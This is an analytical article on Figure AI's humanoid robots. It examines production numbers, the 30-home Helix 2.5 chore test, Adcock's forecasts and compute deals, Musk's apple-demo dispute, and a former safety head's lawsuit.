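In *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, Koetsier (2026) listed the 1,000th robot among the announcements from the November staff meeting. According to AlgeriaTech, Adcock had already announced it in July, and Figure gave that robot a gold finish to mark the occasion.

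Figure built about 650 robots in the three months before that announcement. At that pace, it would build about 2,700 a year, a little under a quarter of the planned 12,000. eWeek's *Figure's Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* (2026) gives a rate of one robot an hour, which is consistent with that pace if the line ran for about 52 hours a week. At one robot an hour, a line running around the clock would build only 8,760 a year.

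At the same pace, Figure would have built more than 1,800 robots by mid-November, when Adcock told the Moonshots podcast that it had "well over a thousand" on its campus. The rest may have gone elsewhere, or production may have slowed while Figure finished designing the next model, Figure 04. He also said BotQ could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate, nearly 15 times its pace between April and July.

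Figure reported in a post about its production ramp that more than 80% of robots passed their final tests the first time, and that each robot went through more than 80 functional checks. Koetsier reported that a Figure 03 costs 90% less than its predecessor, but the percentage alone does not show whether the robot is cheap enough to replace a worker.

Figure has published little about where its robots work. Its named customers are BMW, which said in October that it had no Figure robots at its plant, and the retail group Catalyst Brands. If more than 1,000 robots are on the campus, they outnumber the staff, and Figure still has most of the robots it has built. Keeping them could be sensible for testing and data collection, but it means production figures are not evidence of demand.

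### The test in 30 rented homes

A household robot has to work in rooms it has never seen, because a company cannot afford to train it separately for every customer's home. Figure tested whether its robots could do this using Helix 2.5, a new version of its AI model. On September 17, 2026, Adcock (2026) announced on X that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and put its robots to work there "without any new training".

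Helix 2.5 learned in two stages. Figure first trained it on Index, a large collection of videos in which people do everyday tasks. The company then trained it on a smaller set of data for each chore in the test, collected in other places. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a detailed Chinese account of Figure's own post, describes what the robot had to do to succeed at each chore:

- In the living room, put away all of the 13 to 15 toys lying around.
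- In the bedroom, pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into the top third of the bed and leave the bedding flat.
- With the towels, fold them completely and place them in a basket.

The robot got no credit for partly finishing a chore, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in even once for safety. Figure changed the starting arrangement for every trial, and an AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the training data for the three chores. The evaluation was also blind, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

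The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. Figure ran the same test with a comparison model that had the same design and the same training on the three chores but had not been trained on Index, and it succeeded in 9% of trials. The gap is far too large to be chance, and because Figure kept everything else the same, it is good evidence that videos of people can teach a robot something useful in unfamiliar homes. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, so the model had not been trained mostly on videos of those chores.

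*Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* (Koetsier, 2026) called the result a sixfold jump, but the 9% came from the comparison model, not an earlier Helix. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, had about the same success rate as Helix 2.5 when working in a single place where Figure had collected training data. Helix 2.5 matched that rate in 30 homes it had not trained in, with half as much data for each chore.

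Figure's term for the test, "zero-shot", could also be misread. A result is zero-shot if the model had no training data specific to the place or the task. Here the term applies to the homes and the objects in them, but not to the chores. The test does not show how the robot would handle a chore that Figure never prepared it to do.

This may be part of what critics in the industry had in mind. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the field said Helix 2.5 could not generalize at all. If Figure's numbers are right, that claim goes too far, because the robot transferred three skills to new homes. A fairer objection is that three chores are very few.

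Figure also chose the homes and chores and ran the test itself. Adcock posted four hours of footage, much more than companies usually release, but it cannot show all 420 trials at normal speed because four hours allows only about 34 seconds for each. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

A success rate of 56% is also low for a household product. If each chore independently had that chance of success, the robot would complete three in a row about 18% of the time and five in a row about 6%. The strict scoring somewhat understates how useful the robot would be in practice, since it would still have helped if it missed one toy out of 15. 腾讯科技 notes that the robot could also correct some of its own mistakes, for example by walking around to the other side of the bed.

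### Forecasts, data and computing power

Adcock's forecasts go well beyond these results. In October 2025 he told Time that "every home will have a humanoid" within ten years. The United States alone has more than 130 million households. Supplying each with one robot by 2035 would take about 13 million robots a year, more than 300 times what he says BotQ could build at full rate.

In early November 2026 Adcock told his staff that Figure might have created "baby AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task a person can. Adcock meant the first signs of general intelligence in robots, in a new model trained on Index, and he called it the most significant moment of his career in robotics. "Baby AGI" has no agreed meaning, so no experiment could prove him wrong. Repeating the 30-home test with chores the model had never practiced would be more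 informative. At the same meeting he called Figure 04 "the iPhone 1 version of humanoids", but he has not said when he will show it.

Adcock made his most testable forecast in the Moonshots interview, published on November 16, 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., he said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home "in the next sub six months, perhaps even sooner", which means by about mid-May 2027. He stressed that he could not promise it. He also separated this goal from selling the robot, which he said would happen only after Figure had proved it safe and reliable.

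In October 2026 a Forbes profile argued that Figure's robots were still far from doing what Adcock said they would do next. He attributes the gap to limited training resources, and said in September, when Figure announced a deal for computing power with the London firm Nscale, that the company was "largely constrained by data and compute". On this view, the robot's basic design works, and more training will make it capable of almost any physical job.

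Figure has some evidence that more Index data improves its models. It trained four models on increasing amounts of the data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement by a predictable amount. Figure used only the models trained on less data to forecast the last model's error, almost exactly, before training it. Language models improve with more data in a similar way, and the pattern gives Figure a reason to keep paying for videos.

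But this experiment measured errors in predicting movements, not completed chores. A steady fall in those errors does not guarantee that the robot will complete steadily more chores, especially long ones that a single dropped object can ruin. More data also will not stop parts from failing, as Figure 02's forearm did at BMW.

Figure is spending heavily on Adcock's theory. It planned to pay people $1 billion in a year to film themselves doing chores. By November, Koetsier reported, Index had 37.5 million videos and 210,000 people uploading each week from 112 countries, and Figure was taking in 81 minutes of training data every second. In September the rate had been about 35 minutes. If all the November data came from those uploaders, each would be providing just under four hours a week, so the numbers are at least consistent with each other.

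The Nscale deal starts at $3.5 billion and could grow to more than $6 billion. Figure had a little over $2 billion in cash in November, so even if it pays Nscale over several years, it will probably need to raise more money or earn far more from customers.

The deal provides for up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, starting in the second half of 2027. Most of them will arrive after the six months in which Adcock hopes to solve household chores, which is a problem for his forecast if Figure is limited by computing power.

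Skeptics have also underestimated household robots. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published increasingly hard challenges for humanoids, such as opening a door with a round doorknob. Holson thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots met the challenges within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Their success makes rapid progress in homes more plausible, though doing a chore once for a challenge is much easier than doing chores for hours in any home.

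### Elon Musk and the apple

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid, Optimus, has questioned Figure's videos more than once. When Figure released a video of a robot tidying a living room with Helix 02, Musk asked publicly whether a person was controlling the robot remotely. Adcock replied that it was fully autonomous, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Posts Helix 02 Humanoid Demo Claiming Fully Autonomous Home Chores*.

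Musk made a broader criticism at the TomorrowX summit on November 18, 2026. He said companies had arranged most humanoid demonstrations in advance and that the robots could not do arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. He gave the example of a robot that picks up an apple from a table but cannot find it once someone moves the table.

Adcock answered on November 23 with a 41-second video, which 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) describes. A Figure 03 picks up an apple on request and puts it back. When a person then moves the table and asks again, the robot walks to the table's new position and picks up the apple. Adcock called this "zero shot and fully autonomous".

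If the robot was working on its own, the clip disproves Musk's example, because a robot repeating recorded movements would have reached for the place where the apple used to be. But one successful take does not show how many attempts failed, and a viewer cannot tell whether someone was operating the robot off camera. 快科技 also pointed out that the video could not prove the robot would cope with every unfamiliar environment.

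Musk had also set an easy test. To find an apple again after someone moves the table, a robot has to look before it reaches, which is much easier than doing arbitrary tasks in an unfamiliar place. Adcock already had a better answer in the September test, which included hundreds of trials in unfamiliar homes and had a published failure rate. That test is evidence against Musk's claim about unfamiliar surroundings, but not against his claim about arbitrary tasks.

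Neither Musk nor Adcock is a neutral judge. Musk promised to demonstrate Optimus within a month or two, without staging or preprogrammed movements, but the demonstration will face the same doubts if it is a short film. Adcock said in the Moonshots interview that Figure's closest competitor was "the collective China", not Tesla.

### The safety lawsuit

In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned executives, including Adcock, that its robots were dangerous. He said the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". CNBC first reported the case.

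Figure denied the accusation. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. As of early December 2026, neither side's claims had been tested at trial.

The case raises separate questions about why Figure fired Gruendel and whether its robots are safe enough to work near people. Figure could have had other reasons to dismiss him even if he was right about the robots, or it could have punished him for an exaggerated warning. The robots' strength alone does not show whether they are safe enough, because many factory machines could kill a person. Factories usually keep people away from those machines, but a family cannot do that with a robot that does housework.

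Adcock says Figure must prove its robots are safe and reliable before it sells them to households. He also expects to lease home robots instead of selling them, which would make it easier for Figure to take back a dangerous one. The policy is cautious, but it lets Figure decide what counts as proof.

The changes to Figure 03 address only some of the risks. Soft coverings reduce the harm from a light bump, and a safer battery reduces the risk of fire, but neither limits the force of an arm that moves when it should not. In the home test, Figure rightly counted every safety intervention as a failed trial, but the 56% success rate does not show how many of the 183 failures happened because a person had to stop the robot.

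### Cover and Hark

Adcock has started two other companies while running Figure. He founded Cover in 2023 to develop weapon-detection technology to prevent school shootings. In 2025 he founded Hark, which develops AI models and devices. Hark raised $700 million at a $6 billion valuation in May 2026. Adcock runs it from an office near Figure's.

Hark is large enough to compete with Figure for Adcock's time, and a flat organization like Figure's depends more than most on its chief executive being available. His financial interest is still mainly in Figure. Forbes estimated his fortune at $23 billion in October 2026, and Hark would account for only $6 billion of that even if he owned all of it. The companies may also compete for computing power, because Hark needs it to develop its models and Adcock says a shortage of it is holding Figure back.
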